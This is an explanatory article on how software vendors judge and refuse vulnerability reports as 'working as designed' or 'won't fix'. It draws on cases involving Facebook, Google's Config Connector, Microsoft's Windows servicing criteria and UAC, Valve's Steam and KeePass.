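# "Working as designed" and won't-fix disputes in software vulnerability reporting

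## How a vulnerability report is judged and refused

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to break its security policy, whether written or implicit. Many software companies invite outsiders, usually called security researchers, to report such weaknesses in private. The vendor, which is the company or project that makes and maintains the product, then decides what to do about the report, and quite often refuses it. It may answer that the product is "working as designed", meaning that its engineers intended the behaviour and so there is no vulnerability. Or it may answer "won't fix", meaning that it will not change the product, whether or not it accepts that there is a flaw. Researchers dispute both answers, sometimes for months and in public, partly because the vendor usually wrote the policy it uses to judge the report.

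In August 2013, Facebook refused a report from Khalil Shreateh, a Palestinian researcher who had found a way to post on any user's timeline, including those of people who had never accepted him as a friend. He tried it on Sarah Goodin, who had been at college with Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and sent Facebook a link to the post. According to The Verge, he warned the security team that they might not see it, because Goodin showed her timeline only to friends, and he attached a screenshot. Facebook first replied that the link gave an error, and then replied "sorry this is not a bug". Shreateh recounted the second reply in a message that he used the flaw to post on Zuckerberg's own page, and which appears in Graham Cluley's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Facebook page hacked by peeved security researcher*. Facebook fixed the bug, disabled his account and refused him a reward because he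 had broken its terms of service, as AFP reported in *No reward for hacking Zuckerberg Facebook page* (2013).

By "not a bug", Facebook seems to have meant that it could not reproduce the behaviour, rather than that it had examined the behaviour and concluded it was intended. Joe Sullivan, then the chief security officer, admitted that his team had been "too hasty and dismissive", TNW reported, and explained that the lack of detail had made the report look like "yet another misrouted user report". He promised clearer emails about what the team needs to confirm a bug, and better instructions for researchers, but he kept the rule against paying people who test flaws on real users. In *Facebook admits mistakes, but still won’t pay out to researcher*, Cluley agreed with Facebook's decision not to pay, arguing that Shreateh could have used test accounts or asked journalists or other researchers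 for help. In *a bug worth 4200$*, another researcher describes a report from the same year that Facebook dismissed at first, probably in part because he had explained it badly, and then confirmed, patched and paid for once he sent a real-world example.

### From private report to public notice

Shreateh was trying to follow the usual route, coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after the vendor has had time to respond. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between researchers and vendors, describes the ideal version in *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. The vendor checks the researcher's report, acknowledges it and gives a date for the patch. The researcher may test the patch before release, and the two sides exchange draft advisories, then publish on the same day. The flaw then normally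 gets an entry in the CVE catalogue, which assigns it a common identifier.

Governments now publish advice on how vendors should handle vulnerability reports. The fullest recent example is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British agencies. The agencies want each vendor to state publicly the minimum that a report must contain, such as a summary or a proof of concept (a demonstration that the flaw works). They want researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as they need to confirm it. They also want vendors to reply within a set time, such as two to three business days, and to keep vulnerability reports out of customer support channels, where staff may overlook or undervalue them. Facebook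 had a dedicated channel in 2013 and still mistook a report for a support query, so a separate channel helps only if the people reading the reports ask for missing information.

Next comes triage, the quick sorting that decides who looks at a report and how soon. The people doing it expect most reports to be wrong, with good reason. Google states in *I want to report a technical security or an abuse risk* that around 90% of the reports it receives do not describe security vulnerabilities. For example, a user may report receiving mail meant for somebody with a similar name, most likely because that other person mistyped their own address. Google gets about 200 reports a week, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, and a Facebook engineer spoke in 2013 of hundreds every day. At that volume, a badly written report of a real flaw looks much like the invalid ones.

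After triage, a security engineer tries to reproduce the behaviour and works out what an attacker would gain. CERT/CC warns in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure* that some reports fail here for lack of detail. The vendor rates the severity of the rest, often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale that runs to 10. CISA and its partners caution vendors against assuming at this step that customers have followed hardening advice, the recommended settings that make an installation safer. A flaw that is harmless in a perfectly configured installation may be serious in the ones customers actually run.

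If the vendor decides to fix the flaw, the agencies advise it to let the researcher check the repair, to look for other flaws of the same class, and to publish an advisory readable without a login. They also advise against silent fixes, which remove a problem without public notice, because customers are far less likely to install an update when they don't know what it repairs. An uneventful case takes a couple of months. On November 16, 2025, the security company Tenable told Google about a flaw in Google Cloud's logging service that could run up another customer's costs. According to the timeline in Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cloud Logging Cross-Tenant Denial of Wallet*, Google accepted the report on December 5, marked it fixed on January 28 and awarded a bounty on February 4, eighty days after the first message.

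A reporting platform or a coordinator may act between the researcher and the vendor. The platform that CISA (2021) set up for US federal agencies takes in reports, sorts them and sends them to the agency concerned. It pays no bounties and is run with help from Bugcrowd, a commercial platform, according to ITPro's *CISA launches security bug reporting program*. Elsewhere, companies like Bugcrowd also pass rewards to researchers. A coordinator such as CERT/CC chases vendors who do not answer, manages cases that involve several vendors, and may test a flaw independently when the researcher and vendor disagree about whether it exists or how serious it is. Its opinion is influential but does not bind the vendor. In 2026 CERT/CC agreed with the researcher Justin O'Leary about a flaw in Microsoft's Azure cloud that Microsoft had rejected, but there was still no CVE record, according to Sharma (2026)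 in *Microsoft rejects critical Azure vulnerability report, no CVE issued*.

Once a vendor has reviewed a report and declined to act, the researcher's implied obligation to the process is over, according to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, and he or she may publish or bring in a coordinator. Yıldırım (2013), in *Facebook Url Redirection Vulnerability*, reported a flaw to Facebook on July 10, heard that the behaviour was expected, and published on July 11 because he saw no reason not to. CommonsWare, in *How Does Responsible Disclosure Work*, asked what to do about a vendor that had rated his report "Moderate" and then, ten days after he filed it, called the behaviour "working as intended". The vendor's guidelines asked for 90 days of silence, but on CERT/CC's reasoning he did not have to wait out the other 80. It is hard to see how a vendor could argue otherwise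 after telling him there was nothing to protect. Users may lose by this, since they get a public description of the flaw and no patch.

### Vulnerability, fix and reward

People on both sides of these disputes tend to treat three decisions as one: whether the behaviour is a vulnerability, whether the vendor will change the product, and whether the report earns money. Facebook, for example, eventually agreed that Shreateh had found a vulnerability, and it fixed the flaw but paid him nothing. A vendor can also admit a flaw and leave it unfixed. Google's listed reasons for closing a report include a security impact so small that the company has "decided to accept the risk". Rewards follow the rules of a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports within a stated scope, and that scope may exclude real flaws. CERT/CC advises vendors to handle an out-of-scope vulnerability like any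 other if they can fix it.

O'Leary's dispute with Google over a flaw he named ConfigConfusion publicly showed that the three decisions are separate. The flaw involves Config Connector, an add-on for Kubernetes, the widely used system for running software across clusters of machines. Developers describe the cloud resources they want in a file, and Config Connector creates those resources in Google Cloud using its own account. Varonis' *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2026) explains that developers never hold cloud credentials under this arrangement, so they cannot leak them. But if an administrator has given Config Connector's account power over the whole organisation, a developer with access to one small part of the cluster, and permission to submit requests about access rights, can use it to become an owner of everything in that organisation. Kubernetes checks that the developer may submit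 the request, and Google Cloud checks that Config Connector may carry it out, but neither checks whether the developer should have that power. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program with broad authority that acts for people who have less.

O'Leary reported the issue to Google on March 8, 2026. On March 27 a Google engineer replied "Nice catch!", filed a bug with the product team and told him to check his payment settings. Google marked the report P1 for priority and S1 for severity. Eleven days later, Google told him that its reward panel had found the software to be working as intended. *Google told researcher 'Nice catch!' Then denied bug bounty* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Google also said the refusal of a bounty did not mean the product team would leave the issue unfixed. On May 1, Google told MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, "We do not believe it is a vulnerability,"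 according to the dated table in *ConfigConfusion* (O'Leary, 2026). When O'Leary went public on June 18, Google had issued no patch and paid no bounty, and the report was still marked P1, S1 and accepted.

O'Leary takes the status as proof that Google knew it had a real vulnerability: "They're fixing it. They're just not paying for it." That claims more than the record supports. Google explains that priority serves only to sort incoming reports, and that "Accepted" means an engineer has decided to file a bug with the product team. The panel can still find afterwards that the product works as intended, so the engineer's enthusiasm and the panel's refusal are both ordinary steps in the procedure. The label that remained does not fit, because Google has a "Won't fix" status for behaviour it considers intended and had not applied it ten weeks after the panel's decision. Google may have meant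 to make the product safer without conceding a vulnerability, which would be reasonable, but customers could not have told whether a repair was coming.

O'Leary also points out that Google first added Config Connector to its list of reward tiers on March 20, twelve days after his report, and placed it in the lowest tier. The timing suggests a connection to his report, but it does not show why Google made the change.

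### The grounds for refusal

Some refusals raise no question of principle, because the report duplicates an earlier one or nobody can reproduce it. Better evidence usually settles these cases, as it did at Facebook. In the lasting disputes, both sides agree on what the product does, and vendors tend to rely on one or more of three arguments.

One ground for refusing a report is that the attacker already has the access. If an attack requires an administrator's powers and yields an administrator's powers, the attacker has gained nothing. Google made this argument about ConfigConfusion in a statement that appears in Slashdot's *Google Told Researcher 'Nice Catch!' Then Denied Bug Bounty*. It said that the attack works only through a Config Connector account to which the organisation has given administrator rights, and that the attacker must first get inside the organisation's environment. O'Leary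 measures the gain against the person's own access rather than the program's. His attacker is an intern or a contractor who is already inside but holds no Google Cloud permissions, and who therefore gains an enormous amount of access.

A vendor may instead answer that the harm is too small, or that the attack works only if the victim takes part, for example by following a link or approving a prompt. Yıldırım's redirection flaw was of this general type. Such a flaw lets someone write a link that starts at a trusted site but leads to another, and it harms only people who click. Google's "accept the risk" answer also belongs here, because Google concedes that the behaviour has some security impact and disputes only how much.

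The remaining argument is that the feature works as the vendor intended and the customer must configure it safely. Google also made this argument, saying that granting Config Connector's account such broad rights goes against its published best practices. Several Slashdot readers agreed. One quoted a line from Google's bounty rules that excludes insecure customer configurations, and another observed that the product is meant to act on users' behalf through a more powerful account. Varonis calls Google's explanation "technically accurate" but says the documentation does not make the danger obvious. An administrator sets what Config Connector may do in one place and what developers may ask of it in another, and may never notice that the two settings combine. People also grant broad permissions because working out the exact ones is hard.

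A fix would not be simple either, because checking each developer's own cloud permissions would require Google to give developers the cloud identities that Config Connector is meant to make unnecessary. Amazon's and Microsoft's equivalents limit the damage instead. Amazon's uses a separate controller for each service, and Microsoft's lets each section of a cluster have its own identity.

Google can easily defend its position on the bounty, since it writes the rules of its own programme. Its claim that there is no vulnerability looks weaker beside the guide that CISA and its partners issued four weeks later. The guide defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in "software, hardware, or configuration". It also warns against assuming that customers have hardened their systems, which applies directly to a defence based on best practices. However, the guide is advice, and Google is free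 to use a different definition.

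## How Microsoft decides which Windows flaws to fix

Microsoft has tried to settle disputes over Windows flaws in advance by publishing a list of the protections it will defend and some that it won't. The list appears in *Microsoft Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, which explains how the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), the team that handles vulnerability reports, decides whether to service a flaw. Microsoft uses "servicing" to mean addressing a vulnerability with a security update or official guidance, usually on the second Tuesday of the month.

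MSRC asks whether the flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or a security feature, and whether it is severe enough to meet the bar for servicing. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to release an update or guidance for the affected versions that it still supports, "where commercially reasonable". If either answer is no, the result for the researcher is effectively "won't fix", because Microsoft only considers the flaw for the next version of Windows and doesn't release a security update for the current one unless it makes an exception.

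### What Microsoft promises to defend

A security boundary separates parts of a system that have different levels of trust, and Microsoft promises to defend it. The first table in the criteria lists ten boundaries for Windows, including those between one user and another, between one virtual machine and another, and between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each has a one-sentence goal. For the user boundary, the goal is that nobody can access or tamper with another user's code and data without authorisation. Researchers can compare a finding with the relevant goal before writing a report.

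The next table lists eleven security features whose flaws Microsoft also intends to fix, because it expects no design limitation to keep the features from meeting their goals. One is BitLocker, which encrypts a disk so that nobody can read its data while the device is off. Some features have exclusions. For Windows Defender Application Control, which limits the programs a device will run, Microsoft excludes bypasses that need administrator rights or misuse a program the device's policy already allows.

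The last table lists sixteen defence-in-depth features, which make attacks harder but which Microsoft does not promise will stop them. Address space layout randomisation, a typical example, scatters a program's data around memory so that an attacker cannot easily predict where to find it. Microsoft argues that bypassing such a feature poses no direct risk, because the attacker still needs a flaw in a security boundary or a trick such as social engineering. Microsoft still pays bounties for some of these bypasses, as The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* noted in 2018, when Microsoft first published a draft of the criteria.

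Two clauses outside the tables are important in disputes. Under the first, Windows components are not boundaries "unless explicitly named as such", so the presumption is against a researcher who finds a flaw in something the tables omit. The second lets Microsoft decide at any time whether to address a report "based on the assessed risk". Researchers can therefore cite the tables as evidence of Microsoft's normal practice, but they cannot hold the company to them.

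### How severe is severe enough

Microsoft rates severity with a separate document that it calls a bug bar. The current edition, *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity Classification for Windows*, sorts flaws into Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. On a personal computer, a Critical flaw lets an attacker take over the machine during ordinary use with no warning or prompt. If a prompt appears first, the flaw is usually Important, regardless of how clear the prompt is or how likely people are to click through it. A flaw that lets a document crash the whole machine is Moderate, and one that lets it crash only the application is Low.

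According to The Register, under the 2018 draft of the criteria Microsoft fixed only flaws rated Important or higher. The current criteria do not name a cut-off, which gives MSRC some discretion, but researchers cannot count on an update for a flaw rated Moderate.

Two of Microsoft's rating rules favour researchers. The first limits how far user interaction can lower a rating. Following a link in an email does not count as "extensive" interaction, a term Microsoft keeps for actions such as typing in a web address or clicking through several dialogs, and no amount of interaction can lower a privilege escalation (gaining more access to a system than one was granted) below Important. Under the second rule, if a vulnerability becomes more dangerous when an attacker combines it with "by design" behaviour, Microsoft rates the vulnerability at the more dangerous level, even though it would refuse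 a report about that behaviour alone.

### Three reports worked through

Suppose a program running under a non-administrator account can alter the kernel's memory. The kernel boundary is meant to prevent this, so the flaw violates a boundary. The flaw also lets the program's user do anything an administrator can, and the bug bar rates a local user's rise to administrator as Important. The answer to both questions is yes, so Microsoft should release an update.

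Now suppose that the same program starts with administrator rights. The flaw may be in the same line of code, but Microsoft states that the division between administrator and kernel is not a security boundary. It reasons that administrators already control the device's security and can turn off its protections or uninstall its security updates, so stopping them at the kernel would achieve little. Under its bug bar, administrator scenarios likewise "do not have security concerns by definition". Microsoft therefore rejects the report, though it may treat the flaw as a reliability problem. The exclusion also affects Shielded Virtual Machines, which are meant to protect a virtual machine from a malicious administrator of its host computer. Because that protection depends on the administrator not reaching the kernel, Microsoft does not service it by default either.

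User Account Control (UAC) is the case people argue about most. When a member of the Administrators group signs in, Windows runs most of that person's programs with limited rights, and UAC asks for consent before giving any program full rights. A UAC bypass gives a program full rights without asking. In ordinary language this is a privilege escalation, but Microsoft classes UAC as a defence-in-depth feature, which gets no servicing or bounty, so the report fails on the boundary question whatever its severity. Microsoft's *Creating an object on the other side of the airtight hatchway* (2017) discusses a report that a signed-in administrator could use Task Manager to start any program with full rights and no prompt, and concludes that this "isn't yet a security vulnerability".

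The technical reason, according to James Forshaw of Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, is that the limited and the full-rights programs run under the same user account and share its files and settings, so a limited program has many ways to influence a more powerful one. Microsoft knew this from the beginning. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, wrote in the Windows Vista era that UAC did not define a boundary, and that ways around it, "regardless of ease or scope, are not security bugs", as Neowin's *Microsoft: UAC not a Security Feature* recorded. He explained that the designers had deliberately left ways around it for convenience and to keep older applications working.

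The bug bar is somewhat at odds with this position. In it, Microsoft defines a "security assurance" as protection that it has led customers to rely on. Microsoft's example is that programs with normal user privileges cannot gain administrator privileges unless somebody supplies an administrator's credentials in an authorised way. A UAC bypass seems to break that assurance. But Microsoft rates broken assurances as Moderate and says only that it may publish an advisory about them. In the client software section of the 2021 edition, Microsoft said that it would publish one.

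Microsoft would probably treat a UAC bypass differently on a computer whose user is not an administrator. UAC then requires the password of a separate administrator account, so a program that bypassed it would be acting as another user, which violates the user boundary.

### Exceptions for Mark of the Web

Windows attaches a label called Mark of the Web to files from the internet so that Windows and other programs can warn people before they open them. Microsoft classes the label as a defence-in-depth feature and lists it as ineligible for security updates or bug bounties. Yet it released security updates for two bypasses that attackers were already using, CVE-2022-41091 in November 2022 and CVE-2024-38217 in September 2024.

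These updates do not break Microsoft's rules, which let it act on assessed risk. It also used that discretion to patch the Follina and DogWalk flaws after first rejecting them. But a researcher who finds a Mark of the Web bypass before any criminal does can expect Microsoft to refuse to fix it, even though the company may fix the same bypass once it has harmed people. If active attacks can change the decision, as these two cases suggest, early reporting loses some of its value in the areas where Microsoft promises least.

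### How the criteria have changed

Microsoft published its draft on June 12, 2018, as "Security Servicing Commitments for Windows". According to The Register, the draft's boundary question was whether a flaw violated "a promise" that Microsoft had "committed to defending", and Microsoft said a flaw "will be addressed" if the answer to both questions is yes. The first full version, that September, replaced "commitments" with "criteria". The current text refers to a "goal or intent" instead of a promise, and Microsoft now *intends* to address a qualifying flaw. The procedure is the same, but the new wording would make it harder for a researcher to accuse the company of breaking its word.

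The revisions since then have moved individual items.

| Date | Change to the criteria |
|---|---|
| September 10, 2018 | First full version |
| January 15, 2019 | Windows Server Containers and administrator-to-kernel named as non-boundaries |
| January 24, 2020 | Hyper-V Administrators group named as a non-boundary; administrator-to-kernel entry updated |
| May 14, 2021 | Description of container security updated |
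| October 24, 2024 | Secure Kernel added to the kernel boundary; boundary added for virtualization-based security |
| May 20, 2026 | Keys and credentials added to the serviced features |

In 2019 and 2020, Microsoft mostly spelled out what it would not defend. The two latest revisions add promises, some of which hold even against administrators. The administrator-to-kernel exclusion covers only the main kernel, not the Secure Kernel, a small second kernel that Windows isolates using virtualization. A feature in the 2026 revision protects cryptographic keys, with the stated goal that "an admin-level attacker" cannot export them. The argument that an administrator already controls everything therefore applies to less of Windows than it did, because Microsoft has built parts that administrators are not supposed to reach.

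In January 2026 Microsoft patched a flaw that let code move from one trust level within virtualization-based security to a higher one. In the monthly patch review from the Zero Day Initiative (2026), a programme that buys vulnerability reports from researchers, the reviewer wrote that this was the first such patch he could recall. He also thought Microsoft's CVSS score of 6.7 was too low and proposed 8.2 because the attacker crosses from one trust level into another.

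### The Windows 7 dispute of 2009

Microsoft had publicly changed its mind about UAC long before it wrote the criteria. Vista's constant prompts had annoyed people, and the test version of Windows 7 came with a quieter default that did not ask before changes to Windows settings, including UAC's own level. On January 30, 2009, the blogger Long Zheng pointed out on istartedsomething (2009) that a program could therefore switch UAC off without the user doing anything. He thought the flaw was very easy to fix, and said he was publishing mainly because Microsoft had marked it "by design" in its feedback channel for testers and hinted that it would stay.

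Zheng wanted Windows to show a prompt whenever anyone changed the UAC level. Without it, he warned in The Register (2009), a malicious program could switch UAC off, restart the computer and then run with full administrator rights. A Microsoft spokesman at first told reporters, "I can tell you that this is not a vulnerability", according to Computerworld's *Microsoft denies Windows 7 UAC vulnerability*. Zheng and another enthusiast then published a second flaw in the new UAC, and Microsoft promised two changes for the release candidate, the near-final test version, according to Neowin's *Updated: Microsoft responds to the Windows 7 UAC flaw*. Security and the Net's *Microsoft will fix Windows 7 UAC loophole after all* (2009) had reported the decision by February 5, six days after Zheng's first post.

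Public embarrassment must have played a part, but Microsoft could also give way easily because the product was still in testing, the repair was small, and a security prompt that any program can turn off is hard to defend, whatever the prompt is for. The reversal was also narrower than it looked. Microsoft stopped programs from turning off UAC but kept its view that UAC is not a security boundary. CRN's *Windows 7 UAC Still Contains Major Flaw* later reported Zheng's complaint that, at the default setting, programs could still run code with administrator rights and no alert. Forshaw traces this weakness to auto-elevation, a feature Microsoft added in Windows 7 to reduce the number of prompts. It gives certain Microsoft programs full rights without asking the user, and attackers have learned to use those programs to gain the same rights.

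### Administrator Protection

In November 2024 Microsoft announced a replacement for UAC called Administrator Protection, according to Forrester's *Sudo Coming To Windows?*. The new system removes UAC's underlying weakness by using two accounts. The person works in a limited account, and when a task needs administrator rights, Windows asks for approval and then runs the task under a hidden account with its own files and settings. Windows withdraws the rights when the task ends, and no program gets them automatically.

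On its security blog, Microsoft called "a strong security boundary" the main priority of Administrator Protection's design. In an earlier version of its documentation, preserved in Brink's tutorial *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, Microsoft promised "our support to fix any reported security bugs" and warned readers not to confuse the feature with User Account Control (UAC), which it called "more of a defense-in-depth feature".

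Microsoft asked Forshaw to examine the design before release and assured him that it would fix what he found. He found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently. In January 2026, he reported that Microsoft had fixed all nine, some before release and others through security bulletins.

In the bypass that Forshaw describes in most detail, a limited program could redirect where an administrator's program looked for its files, and so make it load malicious code. He had noticed the underlying behaviour years earlier as a possible way around UAC, but he never found a practical way to use it, and since UAC was not a boundary, "there was no point reporting it". Administrator Protection changed how Windows creates administrator sessions, which made the attack practical, and because the new feature was a boundary, the attack was now worth reporting.

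Other bypasses had long been public. In a second article, Google Project Zero (2026) attributes five of the nine to the permission that Windows gives accessibility programs, such as screen readers, so that they can operate the windows of more powerful programs for disabled users. Forshaw had reported a flaw in the checks on this permission in 2017, and Microsoft eventually fixed it without a bulletin. He had also described another of the weaknesses in a blog post. He writes that it survived into the new feature because "it was just a UAC bypass" and was overlooked. To address this group of bypasses, Microsoft changed the account under which accessibility programs run.

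Once Microsoft had called the feature a boundary, a researcher reported findings he had been keeping to himself, and Microsoft fixed weaknesses it had tolerated for years. The new label was only part of the reason. Microsoft had also redesigned the mechanism and invited one of the world's leading experts on UAC bypasses to attack it. One of the fixes was incomplete, and Project Zero published the flaw before Microsoft had finished fixing it, according to Neowin. Still, the accessibility weaknesses were old, and Microsoft had known of several of them but left them unfixed because its policy allowed it to.

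The promise has since become much less clear. Brink records that Microsoft disabled the feature on December 1, 2025, because of a compatibility problem with applications, and gradually turned it back on in test versions in 2026. On June 9, 2026, a bypass entered the CVE catalogue as CVE-2026-42829, with a score of 7.8, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026). Microsoft rated it Important and issued an official fix, as STAR Labs' *Windows Administrator Protection* (2026) shows. Eleven weeks later, the feature returned to the regular version of Windows 11, switched off by default. Microsoft states in the release notes, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), that the feature "is not classified as a formal security boundary".

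Microsoft gave no reason in the notes. It also removed the boundary claim from the documentation, although Microsoft's *Administrator protection* still says that malware "can no longer silently acquire admin privileges". In late October the servicing criteria did not list the feature in any table, which by default means it is not a boundary. If somebody reported a tenth silent bypass tomorrow, they could cite the June fix and that statement in the documentation, while Microsoft could cite the release notes. Microsoft may well keep fixing these flaws, but since August nobody outside the company can count on it, so researchers who once shelved UAC bypasses have a reason to start shelving bypasses again.

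### Is it better to write the line down?

Microsoft argues mainly that publishing the criteria makes its decisions more predictable. When the first full version appeared, Nate Warfield of MSRC wrote that openness would show researchers how the company assesses risk and which kinds of flaw it intends to fix. Customers also benefit, because the tables show that they cannot rely on UAC to stop malware, which is not obvious from the UAC prompt.

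The other argument is that engineering time is limited. A security update has to work on every supported version of Windows. A public collection of UAC bypasses that Forshaw cites now contains 81 techniques, and patching them one at a time would take a lot of work and leave in place the shared account that causes most of them. A redesign was the better fix, but it broke enough applications that Microsoft had to withdraw it for months. It seems reasonable to save such work for a new version of Windows.

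The case against this policy starts with the fact that attackers rarely use a defence-in-depth bypass by itself, which is the only situation in which Microsoft claims it poses no direct risk. Forshaw notes that malware regularly uses known UAC bypasses, and it is easy to construct an attack that crosses no security boundary. For example, someone with an administrator's account downloads a malicious file from an email, and a Mark of the Web bypass suppresses the warning. The program then bypasses UAC and enters the main kernel. Microsoft doesn't fix the flaws behind any of these steps by default, yet together they give the attacker control of the machine. The bug bar's rule about combinations doesn't help here, because it raises the severity of a vulnerability, and by Microsoft's definitions this attack doesn't contain one.

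Microsoft could fairly reply that the chain depends on a person opening the file and on that person being an administrator. Customers can remove the second condition by using standard accounts. Forshaw advises never running Windows as an administrator, under any version of UAC, and Microsoft recommends standard accounts for the cloud desktops on which Administrator Protection does not yet work. With a standard account, the malicious program would have to cross the user boundary or the kernel boundary, and Microsoft defends both. But Forrester describes administrator rights as the norm in many enterprises, so on many machines the attack does not need to cross either boundary.

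## Refusals because the attacker already has access

Microsoft declines to defend the Windows kernel against administrators on the grounds that the attacker already has the access. Raymond Chen, a long-serving Microsoft engineer, has made this argument on the company's developer blog since at least Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2010). The title comes from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a character trapped in a spaceship's airlock has an escape plan that would work only from the other side of the door. Chen sees the same defect in many vulnerability reports, where the attack works only for somebody who is already past the protection it is supposed to defeat.

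In Microsoft's *Reporting on what you could do*, Chen discusses a report about a program that would load a malicious library if an attacker put one in the Windows system directory. Only administrators can write to that directory, so the attacker goes "from administrator to… administrator". The reporter objected that administrator rights are trivial to obtain and that nearly all malware gets them early on. Chen treats this as irrelevant, and he seems right. If the rights are that easy to get, the flaw to report is whatever makes them easy to get, and the library adds nothing to it.

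Another report, described in Microsoft's 2026 post of the same title, warned that an attacker could disable two security features by changing certain settings. Only administrators can change those settings, which exist to let them decide the machine's security policy. Chen compares the report to calling a lock insecure because the door opens from the inside.

### A before-and-after test

To apply Chen's argument as a test, anyone can list what the attacker could do before using the reported flaw and what the attacker can do afterwards. The flaw is a vulnerability only if the second list includes something the first doesn't.

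Microsoft (2013) agreed to fix one bug but denied that it was a vulnerability. If somebody created a file with a particular name in a particular directory, a later operation would fail and the machine would need a restart. Only administrators could write to the directory, and they can already restart the machine or wipe its disk, so the bug gave them no new abilities. If ordinary users could write there too, the same bug would be a vulnerability, because it would let any of them bring down a computer that other people were using, which they could not otherwise do.

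The first list has to assume the least access the attack needs. Researchers therefore have to include any administrator rights the attack depends on, and vendors can't assume the attacker has more access than that. A report is weak if its second list is no longer than the first. Even a longer list may not settle the dispute, since the vendor may have meant to grant the extra power.

### Steam

Steam, Valve's game store and launcher, installs a Windows service that runs with the highest privileges. In 2019 the researcher Vasily Kravets found that a mistake in how the service set permissions let any program on the computer gain the same privileges. He reported it on June 15 through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform whose staff screened reports for Valve.

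According to Kravets's account, Amonitoring's *Steam Windows Client Local Privilege Escalation 0day*, a HackerOne screener marked his report "not applicable" the next day, citing a rule against attacks that need "the ability to drop files in arbitrary locations on the user's filesystem". Kravets replied that his attack involved no file operations. Another HackerOne employee reproduced the attack and sent the report on for repair on July 2, but a third closed it again on July 20, citing the same rule and another against attacks that need physical access to the device.

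Neither rule fits the attack, and under the test the attacker clearly gains privileges. Before the attack, the attacker's program runs with an ordinary user's rights, like any game that Steam launches. Afterwards, it can switch off the antivirus software and the firewall, hide deep in the system and read other users' files. Under Microsoft's bug bar, the same gain through a flaw in Windows would rate as Important.

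Kravets told HackerOne that he would publish after July 30. One of its employees forbade this on August 2, but he published on August 7. Neowin reported that he had allowed 45 days, half the customary 90, although by his own dates it was 53. The shorter deadline matters less because HackerOne had closed the report and refused to discuss it further.

HackerOne reopened the report that day and asked Kravets to argue further for its importance, but also told him that Valve would not fix something it had found "not applicable". Two days later Valve put a fix into Steam's test version, and on August 13 into the main version. Security Affairs reported that the researcher Xiaoyin Liu then found a way around the fix, and that Valve had paid Kravets nothing and banned him from its bounty programme. Kravets published a second privilege escalation flaw in Steam on August 20.

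This time Valve reacted within hours. bit-tech's *Researcher releases second Steam zero-day vuln* reported that Valve had released a test version addressing both Liu's bypass and the new flaw, and had added local privilege escalation to its bounty programme's scope. Kravets called both moves "great news", though he was still banned. By August 22 Valve had acknowledged a mistake and changed its rules to say explicitly that researchers should report such flaws, according to The Next Web (2019).

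The original rules have some merit. If a malicious file is already on the disk and Steam merely starts it with the user's own rights, the attacker gains nothing, and Valve can reasonably exclude the report. Kravets accepted that malware can do some harm without administrator rights. On a PC whose owner signs in as an administrator, malware could probably have gained full rights anyway through a public UAC bypass. But Steam also runs on computers where people use standard accounts, such as a child's account on a family PC, and there the flaw let malware cross a boundary that Windows is supposed to enforce.

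Because Valve had refused several reports of this kind, Kravets wondered whether it wanted the flaws there as "a kind of legal backdoor". His own timeline suggests instead that screeners applied a rule to an attack it didn't cover, and that Valve left the matter to them until the flaw was public.

### KeePass

KeePass is a password manager that stores passwords in a database encrypted with a master password. It has "triggers", small automations that can, for example, back up the database whenever its owner opens it. Security Boulevard's *Another Password Manager Leak Bug* (2023) attributes to Alex Hernandez a report that anyone who could change KeePass's settings file could add a trigger that exported every password, unencrypted, the next time the owner opened the database. The export happened in the background, and by default KeePass didn't ask for confirmation.

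KeePass had stated its position on this kind of attack by April 2019, according to TechRadar, well before the flaw had a CVE identifier. In KeePass' *Security Issues*, the project accepts that an attacker could misuse the settings file but maintains that this "is not really a security vulnerability of KeePass". The project argues that in a normal installation the file is in the user's profile folder, so someone who can change it can typically change the rest of the folder too, and could set malware to start at the next login or alter the desktop shortcuts. In the portable version the file is next to the program, and the attacker could replace KeePass with malware. Either way, the attacker could capture the master password and copy the database without any trigger.

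HotHardware's *KeePass Devs Downplay Password Theft Vulnerability, What You Need To Know* reports that the developers saw no benefit in encrypting the settings file. They cited an old computer security maxim that if an attacker can persuade you to run his program on your computer, it is no longer your computer.

The weak point is the word "typically", because the attack requires permission to change one file, and somebody might have that without controlling the whole profile, for instance if the owner synchronises KeePass's settings through a shared folder. In the forum thread *Improve the security of password exports*, a user complained that the theft could be set up with Notepad, without any spyware. Dominik Reichl, KeePass's developer, replied that users could already make KeePass ask for the master password before an export by changing a policy option and enforcing it. He also referred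 the user to the project's explanation that only a secure environment prevents these attacks, and the user asked why, in that case, they needed KeePass.

A good answer, which Reichl didn't give in the thread, is that the encryption protects the passwords when somebody gets the database without getting into the computer. The database might come from a lost memory stick or an online backup, and triggers don't affect the protection in those cases.

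Others described the flaw as much worse than it was. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *An attacker who has write access to the KeePass configuration file* (2023) classed it as "Unauthenticated RCE", which normally means that a stranger can run code on a machine remotely without logging in. KeePass had reason to object, because an attacker must first be able to write to the victim's files to exploit this flaw. NIST's *CVE-2023-24055 Detail*, the entry in the US vulnerability database, is tagged "Disputed" and includes the vendor's view that the password database isn't meant to withstand someone with that much access to the PC.

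KeePass nevertheless removed the option to export without the master password in version 2.53.1, so exporting now always requires it. On February 9, 2023, Willy (2023), in *2.53.1*, complained that he had to type his master password twice every time he opened his database, because he used a trigger to make backups. He had gone back to the previous version. Another user told him that this was "by design, not a bug".

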